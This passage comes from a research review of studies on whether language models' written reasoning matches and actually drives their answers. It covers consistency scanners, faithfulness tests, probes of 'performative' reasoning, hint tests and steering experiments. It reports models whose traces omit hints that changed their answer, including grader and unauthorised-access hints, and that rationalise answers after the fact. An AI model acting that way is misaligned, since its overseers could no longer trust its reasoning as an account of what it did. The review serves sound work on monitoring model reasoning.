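| Apparent confusion | The reasoning is incoherent and reaches no conclusion | 4 | 50% |
| Reasoning reversal | The reasoning concludes one thing and the answer commits to another | 7 | 75% |
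| Reasoning abandonment | The answer ignores specific points that the reasoning raised | 7 | 62% |
| Perfunctory reasoning | The reasoning is too thin to have produced the answer | 5 | 83% |

The other 28 of the 60 test transcripts were consistent, had no answer or were borderline. Some of the percentages cannot be right for the stated number of cases (75 per cent of seven is not a whole number), perhaps because they also cover some of the borderline transcripts.

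The most important result is that the scanner identified none of the five planted internal contradictions. It probably flagged most of them under another label, because 94 per cent of the transcripts it called consistent really were. The total number of flagged transcripts may therefore be more reliable than the breakdown by type, and a low count of contradictions in real transcripts is very weak evidence that contradictions are rare. Santano suggests that the planted contradictions may have been too subtle. Recall also depended on the choice of judge. With the same instructions, overall recall was 0.71 for Opus, 0.63 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.39 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

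### Why the rates run from 0 to 26 per cent

Santano then scanned unedited transcripts from Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On MORU, a set of open-ended moral questions, the scanner flagged about 1 per cent of the transcripts from Gemini and DeepSeek and 10 per cent of those from gpt-oss-120b. On three sets of multiple-choice questions about the model's own situation, the rates ranged from 2 to 26 per cent. The scanner flagged no transcripts from a simulated company scenario, but there was only one per model, so that result can be ignored.

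The 26 per cent figure came from Gemini, on questions about which stage of an AI's development a piece of text came from. But Google's software returned only a summary of Gemini's reasoning, and most of the flagged transcripts were labelled "perfunctory". The scanner may have flagged them because the summary left out detail, not because Gemini's reasoning was perfunctory.

The same problem affects one of Gemini's apparent reversals, on a question about a fragment of a software build file. The summary of its reasoning first favoured pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. It ended, however, with the observation that the question looked like part of a test for language models, which "points towards an evaluation context". Gemini answered "pretraining". The answer may really depart from the reasoning, or the full reasoning may have returned to pretraining in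 a passage that the summary left out.

Other flagged transcripts are weak examples of inconsistency. Asked whether it could carry over a chess strategy from one conversation to another, DeepSeek answered "No" with no reasoning. The scanner labelled this as absent reasoning, but there was no reasoning for the answer to contradict. In a MORU question about drilling that might kill organisms, gpt-oss-120b considered offering some general ethical remarks, then ended its reasoning with "We'll do a brief refusal" and refused briefly. The scanner labelled this as abandonment because the answer left out the remarks, although it matched the last line of the reasoning.

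Santano attributes the higher rates on multiple-choice questions to perfunctory reasoning when a model only has to produce a letter. Open-ended moral questions lead to long deliberation, and the answer follows from its conclusion. The labels fit this explanation, since most of the flagged cases had perfunctory or absent reasoning.

The format could also affect the scanner. A multiple-choice letter commits the model to one option, so a reader can easily tell when the reasoning pointed to another. A long answer to a moral question can repeat and qualify the reasoning, which makes it easier to find some connection between the two. The questions also differ in subject matter, and a model may need very little deliberation to say whether it can remember a previous conversation. The format can't be the whole explanation, though, because gpt-oss-120b had a higher rate of departures on the open-ended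 questions than on any of the multiple-choice sets.

### What happens when training rewards only the answer

Both of these studies examined finished models. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) followed a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images as well as text, through training to see whether its answers became less consistent with its reasoning. They trained the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL by reinforcement learning, mostly on questions about counting and where objects are.

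One of their examples, from a model that other researchers had trained in a similar way, shows why this could make the answer depend less on the reasoning. The question is how many curtains are in a picture, and the options include (A) 1 and (C) 2. In its reasoning, the model describes a window with "a single piece covering the window", finds no other curtains and concludes that there is one. It then answers C, which is correct.

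In the training runs, the model wrote eight replies to each question. A reply earned a small reward for putting its reasoning and its answer in the required places, and the full reward only if the answer was also right. Training then made the better-rewarded replies more likely. Suppose three of the eight replies to the curtain question were these:

| Reasoning concludes | Answer | Consistent? | Full reward? |
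|---|---|---|---|
| One curtain | A (1) | Yes | No |
| One curtain | C (2) | No | Yes |
| Two curtains | C (2) | Yes | Yes |

The last two replies earn the same reward, so training makes both more likely, including the false statement about one curtain. It makes the first reply, in which the model followed its own reasoning, less likely. If the model can pick the right number from the image more reliably than it can describe the image in words, replies like the middle one will regularly earn rewards, and the reward will do nothing to correct the description.

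Zhao and colleagues found that as training went on, accuracy on five sets of spatial questions generally rose, while the share of replies whose reasoning was correct and matched the answer tended to fall. The paper plots these trends but gives no exact figures. The gap between the two curves consists of replies that gave the right answer after reasoning that was wrong or supported a different answer. The result is therefore mostly evidence of the reverse failure, in which the answer is better than the reasoning, and a test that scores only answers would show just the improvement. Repeated runs of the same training also varied considerably, sometimes more than runs on different data, so the size of these changes is uncertain.

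A further experiment rewarded consistency as well as correctness. A model judge read each reply during training, and a right answer earned credit only if the reasoning supported it. This helped keep answers and reasoning together, but it went wrong when the researchers combined it with training examples that contained hints. In 40 per cent of cases, the prompt came with a caption or an opening line of reasoning that pointed to an answer, and half of these hints were correct. The researchers wanted the model to learn to check hints against the picture. Instead, training reinforced following the correct hints, which was an easy way to produce a right answer with matching reasoning.

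A reward for consistency also doesn't discourage post-hoc rationalisation, because the judge would score a rationalisation the same as reasoning that produced the answer.

### A judge that only has to compare

The judge in this study, Qwen3-32B, had an easier task than the one Ovalle and colleagues set. It saw the reasoning and the answer together and checked whether the last conclusion in the reasoning matched the answer. Earlier changes of conclusion did not count against the model being judged.

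Zhao and colleagues tested this judge on 600 replies, each of which three people had also labelled. It agreed with the majority in 91.8 per cent of cases. It found 167 of the 175 replies that people considered inconsistent, but it also flagged 41 that they considered consistent, so it slightly overstates the problem. (The rate of 175 in 600 isn't typical of ordinary use, because in two-thirds of the cases the researchers had started the model's reasoning with a misleading sentence.)

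When a false caption for the picture came before the question, the open models also gave right answers that didn't match their reasoning, in roughly 10 to 15 per cent of replies. In one case, the caption said some books were behind a set of shelves and added that this could be wrong. The model argued at length that the shelves were closer to the camera, then correctly answered "books".

The answers of the commercial models o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched their reasoning much more often, with and without misleading text. However, these models reason privately before they write the reasoning that the prompt asked for in their replies. The judge may therefore have read a tidy account written after the model had already worked out the answer.

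### Looking for contradictions sentence by sentence

A cheaper way to find contradictions is to use an entailment model, a small network trained to label pairs of sentences. Given two sentences, it predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026), in *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, ran such a model over every pair of neighbouring sentences in the replies of seven language models to 975 questions. Their coherence score for a single reply is

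1 − (neighbouring pairs labelled as contradictions) ÷ (all neighbouring pairs),

and a model's score is the average over its replies. A reply of five sentences has four neighbouring pairs, so one contradiction gives a score of 0.75.

This method would catch the contradiction in "Ben is taller than Carl. Since Carl is taller than Ben, Ben is shorter than both" because the two sentences are adjacent, but it would miss it if another sentence came between them. A one-sentence reply scores a perfect 1 by convention, since it has nothing to contradict. Şenol and colleagues acknowledge that a high score may only mean that the model avoided reasoning.

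The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. Taken literally, this means that between one in seven and one in four pairs of neighbouring sentences contradict each other. But DeepSeek-V3 scored only 0.68 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and still answered 90 per cent of the questions correctly, which would be unlikely if a third of its consecutive steps contradicted each other.

The entailment model is more likely to be mistaking changes for contradictions. In the problem about the bumper cars, a good solution might say "There are 12 people in the queue. After 10 leave, there are 2 people in the queue." Someone who ignores the word "after" will see two incompatible numbers. Arithmetic solutions contain many such sentences. Şenol and colleagues themselves cite earlier work in which scores of this kind correlated only moderately with human judgement, at 0.45 or less.

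### The curtain reply under four methods

These methods differ most clearly when applied to the same text. The table shows how each would classify the curtain reply and a reply that gives the answer C with no reasoning. Only the verdict of Zhao and colleagues' judge on the curtain reply is an actual result. The others follow from the definitions.

| Method | Reasons for one curtain, answers "2" | No reasoning, answers "2" |
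|---|---|---|
| Ovalle and colleagues | Inconsistent, since the judge should pick "1" | Inconsistent, if the judge admits that it can't tell |
| Santano | Inconsistent (reasoning reversal) | Inconsistent (absent reasoning) |
| Zhao and colleagues | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Şenol and colleagues | Probably no contradiction | Perfect score |

The three methods that use a large model as the judge agree on the curtain reply, where the mismatch is plain. The entailment model would probably miss it, because although several sentences in the trace give the number of curtains as one, the letter C contradicts them only if the reader knows that C stands for 2.

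Studies differ in how they score an answer given without reasoning. Zhao and colleagues told their judge to treat it as consistent, while Santano's scanner flags it. A model that often skips its reasoning would look very consistent in one study and very inconsistent in the other, even if it behaved the same way in both. For this reason alone, a rate of 3 per cent from one study can't be compared with a rate of 15 per cent from another.

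### Whether inconsistency predicts a wrong answer

If answers that depart from their reasoning are usually wrong, a consistency check could warn users about errors even when nobody knows the right answer. Şenol and colleagues found no relation between their coherence score and accuracy (a correlation of −0.08). Microsoft's Phi-2 had the lowest accuracy and the highest coherence score. But they compared averages for 28 combinations of model and question set, so the result doesn't show whether an individual reply with a contradiction is more likely to be wrong. The score also wouldn't predict errors if it mostly picks up changing quantities in arithmetic.

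The English results from Ovalle and colleagues imply that between 42 and 56 per cent of inconsistent traces ended in a wrong answer, depending on the model, compared with 11 to 13 per cent of all traces. An inconsistent trace is therefore a warning sign, unless much of the difference arose because the judge knew the answers. But at most 13 per cent of the wrong answers had an inconsistent trace. In the rest, the answer followed from the reasoning, so someone who looked only for inconsistent traces would miss at least 87 per cent of the errors.

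Contradictions *between* traces reveal more errors. Xu, Diao and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, built a benchmark called R2PE from about 38,300 questions and claims that older models such as GPT-3.5 had answered. The model wrote five traces for each one, and its most frequent answer was taken as final. The task is to predict from the five traces whether that answer is wrong.

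The usual method is to count how many of the five answers match, on the assumption that a model that keeps giving the same answer is probably right. This fails when the model is consistently wrong. One question asked for the nationality of the actor who played a Russian hostage taker in the film *Hostage for a Day*. Four of the five traces ended with the same wrong answer, "American". But the traces named different actors, so they couldn't all be right about who played the role, even where they agreed on the nationality.

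Xu and colleagues used an entailment model to detect such clashes. They took two traces at a time and, for each sentence in one, looked for the sentence in the other that supported it best:

score of a pair = min over sentences b of [ max over sentences a of ( ent(a, b) − con(a, b) ) ]

Here ent(a, b) is the probability that sentence a implies sentence b, and con(a, b) is the probability that it contradicts it. The "max" finds the best support for each sentence, and the "min" then keeps only the worst-supported sentence. One badly contradicted claim is therefore enough to pull the score down towards −1. The researchers averaged this over all pairs of traces and combined it with the count of matching answers:

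PDS = (A + P) ÷ 2

P is the average score of the pairs, and A is the number of matching answers, rescaled so that its maximum is 1. When four of five answers match, A is 0.6. If the traces contradict each other strongly enough to give P = −0.8, then PDS = (0.6 − 0.8) ÷ 2 = −0.1. For questions with free-form answers, the method predicts an error whenever PDS is below zero, so it would flag this answer even though four of the five answers match.

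This raised the F1 score for detecting wrong answers by an average of 5.1 points across the 45 parts of the benchmark, compared with counting matching answers. The gain was largest on two sets of questions that require a model to combine several facts (9.8 and 7.0 points) and smaller on GSM8K (4.2). Some of the improvement comes from where the researchers set the threshold, because counting answers was more precise but missed many errors. On a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, the average gain was about 3 points.

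On one of the fact-combining sets, a score based only on contradictions still beat counting matching answers for three of five models, but it gave many false alarms. A sentence can lack support in another trace just because that trace reached the same answer a different way.

Comparing traces in this way could also expose errors that checking each trace alone would miss. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet dated the film *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 in one conversation and after 1999 in another, and each trace agreed with its own answer.

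## Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

A model's answer may conflict with its written reasoning because the model settled on the answer without using that reasoning. In that case, stating a premise correctly can't correct the answer.

Researchers test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning by changing the trace to see whether the answer changes, or by reading the model's internal activity to see when an answer forms. Most of these experiments didn't look for contradictory traces, so they can suggest a cause of such traces but not how many of them it explains.

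### Cutting the trace short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues altered the reasoning traces of a 175-billion-parameter model in four ways. In the truncation test, they cut each trace off before the first sentence and after every sentence, asking for the final answer each time. They counted how often this answer matched the one the model gave after the full trace.

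Suppose a model writes 100 traces of three sentences each, for questions like the one about Anna, Ben and Carl. With no trace, it gives the same answer as with the full one 40 times. After one sentence it does so 50 times, after two 90 times, and after all three 100 times. Plotted against the share of the trace provided, these points form a rising curve, and the area under it is

((0.40 + 0.50)/2 + (0.50 + 0.90)/2 + (0.90 + 1.00)/2) ÷ 3 = 0.70.

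The score is the area *over* the curve, 1 − 0.70 = 0.30. A model that gave the same answer 97, 98, 98 and 100 times would score only 0.02. A higher score means the answer depends more on the trace.

These are the results for six of the eight question sets. The second column gives the same kind of score for a test in which the researchers inserted a mistake.

| Questions | Truncation | Inserted mistake | Accuracy without trace | Accuracy with trace |
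|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU (many school and university subjects) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The trace changed the model's answer more than 60 per cent of the time on AQuA and less than 10 per cent of the time on ARC Easy. Answers can depend on the trace without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA answers depended on it more than answers on any other dataset except AQuA did, yet accuracy on LogiQA rose by only one point.

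To test the effect of inserted mistakes, another model rewrote one sentence of the trace to include an error, and the tested model continued from there. In one problem, 30 per cent of "Huhulians" own a TV and 24 per cent of those own at least four, so 7.2 per cent of all Huhulians own at least four. The altered sentence changed the 24 per cent to 20 per cent. The model then calculated 6 per cent, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67 per cent. Lanham and colleagues say that the model often picks the closest option in such cases, but the correct answer, 7.2, is closer to 6 than 4.67 is. The mistake changed the model's answer, but the new answer doesn't fit the altered trace either.

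When the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed it and corrected it in the sentences that followed. Both cases are scored as signs that the answer doesn't depend on the trace, although a model that corrects a mistake in writing may be making good use of its trace.

The remaining two tests checked whether traces help for some reason other than their content. Rows of dots in place of the trace did not improve accuracy, so extra processing alone doesn't explain the benefit. Accuracy barely changed when another model reworded the trace without seeing the question, so the exact wording is unlikely to carry hidden information.

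Larger models depended less on their traces. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. On addition problems, dependence was lower for larger models and easier sums. This is probably because a stronger model can more often get the answer without written working. All these models are several generations old and their traces averaged four sentences, so the scores don't carry over to reasoning models, which may write hundreds of steps.

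### Dependence or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that tests like these measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Suppose a model calculates 3! (1 × 2 × 3), someone changes the result in its written reasoning from 6 to 8, and the model still answers 6. Under the inserted-mistake test, this counts against the model. But the model can work out 3! from the question alone, and ignoring an obvious error is sensible. The test assumes that the model needs its written reasoning, but it hardly needed it on most of Lanham and colleagues' questions.

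Parcalabescu and Frank also ran several published tests on the same 11 models and five tasks. The verdicts differed widely, which suggests that the tests don't all measure the same property. They add that separate internal processes can produce consistent outputs, and that a shared process can produce contradictory ones. A contradictory trace therefore doesn't prove that the model used separate processes to produce its reasoning and its answer.

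Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, compares how much each word in the question contributes to the model's answer with how much it contributes to the explanation. To estimate these contributions, they hide different combinations of words and record how the probability of the output changes. If "taller" contributed most to the answer and "Anna" contributed most to the explanation, the score would be low. They describe CC-SHAP as a small step towards measuring faithfulness, but still class it as a measure of consistency.

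The objection is convincing about faithfulness but less so about dependence. If changing a trace changes the answer, the trace had some influence, even if it misdescribes the rest of the process. Whether a correct premise can fix a wrong answer depends on that influence.

A related objection is that researchers often test traces on questions the model could answer without them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) cites Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the view that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. AQuA, which had both the largest gain from reasoning and the highest dependence on it, fits this view better than LogiQA does.

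### When the answer forms

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared easy and hard questions for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They tried three ways of predicting each model's final answer from the beginning of its trace. The first used a probe trained to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. The second, forced answering, stopped the trace and made the model choose. In the third, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and identified the answer the text had reached, or reported that there was none yet.

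On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could name an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions, all three started low and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap between the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, where zero means they improved together. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap was 0.435 and 0.227, so that model's text lagged behind its internal state even on the hard questions.

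Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. On a question about the term "New World Order", a probe assigned more than 90 per cent probability to DeepSeek-R1's final answer before the model wrote its first word. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

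In another case, a fact in the question did change the answer partway through. The model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe's prediction at first favoured the Python 2 answer, reaching 90 per cent. When the trace reached the difference between the versions at step 38, both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another answer. The model's internal leaning was wrong until then, so an early leaning doesn't always decide the result.

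This doesn't prove that the sentence caused the switch. Across many traces, the researchers found that neither turning points in the text nor shifts in the probe reliably came first. Turning points such as backtracking were about twice as common per step in traces where the model was less confident (0.045 against 0.020). This tendency is clear, but weaker than the abstract's statement that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts.

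Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked nine open models through seven sets of reasoning questions. At each reasoning step, they used the network's internal state to estimate the probability of the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this passed 0.3. They also checked whether the text had given the correct answer yet. Suppose a trace has six steps, the model commits at step 2, and the text gives the answer at step 5. The two measures agree at step 1, before either shows the answer, and at steps 5 and 6, when both do, so agreement is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent.

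The average was 61.9 per cent. Of the mismatches, 58.0 per cent were steps in which the internal signal hardly changed while the model kept writing. Replacing the text of these steps left accuracy almost unchanged, whereas replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Much of this text evidently had little influence on the answer.

Another 15.5 per cent of the mismatches are labelled "contradictory states", meaning that the internal signal strongly disagreed with whether the text had reached the answer. This share was 28.9 per cent in a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, compared with 7.1 per cent in the ordinary Qwen model it was built on. The label doesn't refer to contradictions between statements in the trace, so these figures don't show that the reasoning model contradicted itself more often in writing.

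Another limitation is that the method tracks only the probability of the *correct* answer, so it can't show when a model settled on a wrong one. A trace in which the model mentions the correct option only to reject it could count as having reached the answer.

Li and colleagues found that reasoning tended to help most where agreement was lowest (a correlation of −0.42). This seems to conflict with the view that traces are more faithful when a model needs them, but the two may be compatible because agreement measures timing. A model could need its early steps to find the answer and still take many more steps to state it. The correlation also depends heavily on one set of planning problems.

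### How much a single step matters

Du and colleagues measured the influence of each step without editing the trace. They stopped the model before a step, let it finish the problem 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They did the same after the step. The difference is the step's advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability of reaching the original answer from the text so far, s, and Q(s, a) is that probability after adding step a. In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, which changed nothing. Later, it wrote that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. That sentence raised the probability from about 52 to 94 per cent, an advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), of 0.42.

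Du and colleagues call a step consequential if they are at least 95 per cent sure that it changes the probability by more than 0.1. In mathematics problems solved by Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, only about 2 per cent of steps met this standard. The rest may still be needed. If a model would write the same necessary calculation every time, that calculation has an advantage of zero, because the probability before that step already accounts for it.

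Model judges were poor at identifying from the text which steps affected the answer. The best judge scored about a ninth of the maximum possible given the measurement noise. Training judges for the task raised this to roughly half for traces with wrong answers, but only to between 10 and 20 per cent for traces with right answers. A reader who finds a correct premise in a trace therefore can't easily tell whether it influenced the answer.

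If early commitment caused most errors, the model should have been likely to give its wrong answer from the first step onwards. That was true of only 1 to 3 per cent of wrong responses without thinking mode, and 12.4 per cent with it. Without thinking mode, the step that most often made a difference in wrong responses was the one that stated the final answer. Du and colleagues suggest that the model often invents a wrong answer at the very end instead of building towards it. This would produce mismatches between the reasoning and the answer, but they didn't check whether the earlier steps supported a different answer.

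Early commitment was much more common when the prompt suggested an answer. On 100 questions about who was in the wrong in a personal conflict, 58 per cent of responses contained at least one consequential step. When the researchers added a cue pointing to one answer, the share fell to 15 per cent, and the model gave the suggested answer 95 per cent of the time.

### What the prompt adds once the trace is known

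A suggestion of this kind can reach the answer through the trace or directly. Jia and colleagues express the difference as a criterion:

I(P; A | C) ≈ 0

P is the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. The expression on the left is the information that the prompt gives about the answer beyond what the chain of thought already gives. If the chain of thought contains everything that mattered, the prompt should add nothing, which they call completeness. They also require sufficiency, meaning that the chain of thought alone leaves little doubt about the answer, and necessity, meaning that changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

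Suppose the prompt asks who is the shortest of Anna, Ben and Carl, and mentions that a professor thinks it is Ben. The trace ends with "Carl is shorter than both". With the prompt hidden, the model gives "Carl" a probability of 97 per cent and "Ben" 3 per cent. With the prompt visible, it gives "Carl" 20 per cent and "Ben" 80. One of Jia and colleagues' measures compares the two sets of probabilities:

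0.20 × ln(0.20 / 0.97) + 0.80 × ln(0.80 / 0.03) ≈ 2.3

Here the prompt is shifting the answer away from the trace. If "Ben" had been an unlucky random draw, hiding the prompt would not have changed the probabilities, and the result would have been zero. The criterion can therefore distinguish these two causes of a mismatch, which look identical in a transcript.

If the professor's opinion led the model to write a false argument for Ben, the trace would still predict "Ben" and could pass the test without mentioning the professor. A harmless trace that ends with "two curtains" can fail because only the prompt lists the options, so the trace doesn't reveal that the right letter is C.

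To check their measures, Jia and colleagues took science questions on which a hint had changed the model's answer. Four model judges decided whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's traces did so in 89.4 per cent of cases, and those of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54.3 per cent. Some of the measures ranked the two models in the same order, though a random ranking of two models would also be right half the time. One measure of necessity reversed the order, and the measure in the example above was unreliable when a model was almost certain of its answer.

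### Hints that change the answer

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a much larger hint test on 12 open reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then with each of six kinds of hint that pointed to a wrong option. In 10,276 cases the model switched to that option. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether the model acknowledged in its reasoning that it had relied on the hint.

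| What the hint told the model | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

The sixth kind of hint reordered the options and rarely worked. Overall, the models acknowledged the hint 69.7 per cent of the time, from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The measured rate depended heavily on the judge. Searching for keywords and then asking three other models gave 82.6 per cent overall. For Qwen3.5-27B, this method gave 98.9 per cent, compared with 68.3 per cent when Claude was the judge.

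Young reports an acknowledgement rate of 74.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. An earlier test by Chen and colleagues found 39 per cent for the same model and 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young attributes the difference between the two DeepSeek-R1 rates partly to the later test's more explicit hints and broader definition of acknowledgement, so the rate depends on the test as well as the model.

The models also mentioned hints far more often in their reasoning than in their final replies. By a rough keyword count, the rates were 87.5 per cent in the reasoning and 28.6 per cent in the replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, they were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Someone who sees only the reply could be puzzled by an answer that the full trace explains.

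Hint tests measure whether a trace mentions the hint, not whether it contradicts the answer. A trace that omits the hint may support the hinted option, or it may support the right option before the model picks the hinted one. Young's acknowledgement rates don't separate these cases. The tests do show that something the trace never mentions can change the answer, which is one way a mismatch between reasoning and answer could arise.

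*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar gap when the evidence changes. After a change to a medical question, the new detail appeared in the models' traces in only 10.5 per cent of cases. In 2.9 per cent, it appeared in the trace and the answer also changed. In two of the models, the answer often changed without the new detail appearing in the trace (52.5 and 35.8 per cent of cases). The 10.5 per cent figure probably exaggerates the problem, since a model can use new evidence without repeating the word.

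### Middle and final layers that favour different answers

Even when the written reasoning affects the calculation of the answer, its influence can fade before the model produces a word. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes the result at each position separately. The model computes its output from the last layer, but researchers can apply the same output step to an earlier layer to see which word scores highest there.

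In *Calibrating Reasoning in Language Models with Internal Consistency*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2024) first tested Llama-2-7B on the PrOntoQA puzzles, which are about wumpuses and other invented creatures. Probes could read the correct answer from the model's internal activity more accurately with each step of reasoning. But near the end of the reasoning, the probes were more accurate on the middle layers than on the later ones, so information pointing to the right answer was present midway through the network but harder to find in the later layers.

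Xie and colleagues then examined the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer. Attention to the question and the reasoning was strongest in the middle layers, while the feed-forward parts that most favoured the final answer were mostly in the late layers. They suggest that the model may reach a correct prediction in the middle layers and fail to use it fully later. This could explain why a trace that leads to Carl is followed by the answer "Ben". However, the evidence is only correlational, since they did not alter any layer to see whether the answer changed. They also did not look specifically at contradictory traces.

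They did find a practical use for the disagreement between layers. For each trace, they calculated the share of earlier layers that favoured the same answer as the last layer, and called this internal consistency. It tended to be lower before wrong answers. They then had the model write 40 traces per question and weighted each trace's vote by its internal consistency score. Suppose three traces answer "Ben" with scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, and two answer "Carl" with 0.9 each. Ben wins an ordinary vote by three to two, but Carl wins the weighted vote by 1.8 to 1.6.

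The paper reports an improvement of 1.8 to 4.9 per cent across four models. The averages in its results show that this is the gain over a single answer from each model. Weighting added only 0.6 to 1.7 points over an ordinary vote among 40 traces with standard step-by-step prompts. Learning which layers to rely on raised that gain to between 1.5 and 2.3 points.

Xie and colleagues also had to rebalance the raw predictions at each layer, because on PrOntoQA the second-to-last layer of Llama-2-7B gave "True" a probability above 90 per cent whatever the question was. A bias like this, or like the lean towards "yes" or "no" detected with probes in Llama 3.3, could make a model's final answer differ from the one its reasoning supports.

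### Producing contradictory traces on purpose

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* comes closest to testing whether committing to an answer early can cause a model to state the premises correctly and still reach the wrong answer. The researchers gave five small models yes-or-no questions on four subjects. A probe could usually predict a model's answer very well before the model wrote any reasoning. The probes did much worse on logical deduction, where reasoning also raised accuracy the most. This again fits the view that written reasoning matters more when a model needs it.

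Replacing the reasoning trace with an ellipsis changed at most 20 per cent of the answers for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and subject. But editing the trace to support the opposite answer often did change the answer. On questions about anachronisms, where reasoning helped least, these edits changed the answer more than half the time for every model. Since a model can reach an answer without a trace and still change it when the trace supports the opposite one, early commitment alone doesn't explain why a model can state the premises correctly and still answer wrongly.

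The researchers then pushed the models towards the wrong answer. They took the average internal activity before "yes" answers, subtracted the average before "no" answers, and called the difference w. While the model wrote, they changed its activity x at every token:

new x = x + αw

A positive α pushes the answer towards "yes", a negative α pushes it towards "no", and a larger absolute value pushes harder. These pushes often reversed correct answers, and did so more reliably than equally large pushes in unrelated directions.

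A model judge then sorted the resulting traces by whether their premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. Some traces supported the new answer with a false premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, which the researchers call non-entailment, the premises were true but the answer didn't follow. These are cases of correct premises and a wrong answer in which the researchers know what they did to cause the error.

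But the push continued while the model produced its final answer, so in a non-entailment case it may have changed only the last word and left the reasoning intact. The experiment shows that an internal push towards an answer can produce this kind of contradiction, but not that an answer formed before the trace does so in ordinary use. In a reasoning model, the pushes seldom changed the answer.

In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) altered questions to make a model's explanation contradict its answer. Their method, MATCHA, has the model answer first and explain afterwards. It inserts stray tokens into the question, chosen to disrupt the explanation without changing the answer. In one problem, Joan has 9 blue balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2. With the altered question, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model correctly gave the total as 16. Its explanation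 contained the sum 9 + 5 + 2 + 2 = 18 and a remark that this didn't match the answer given.

The extra 2 came from the inserted text, which made the last part of the question read "amps-bal and Jessica has 2 blue balloons". The model treated "Amps-bal" as a fourth person, which is not an absurd reading. After such insertions, five small models gave the right answer with wrong reasoning on between 3.7 and 13.7 per cent of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Choosing the tokens carefully accounts for only part of this effect. On GSM8K, random insertions produced it in Llama-3-8B 10.0 per cent of the time, compared with 14.7 per cent for the full method.

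Jiang and colleagues put the answer before the reasoning, as in the reply that opened with "Short answer: Walk", so that a disturbance in the reasoning couldn't affect the answer. Their results show how easily a justification can fail to match an answer the model has already given, but they don't explain contradictions in traces where the reasoning comes first.
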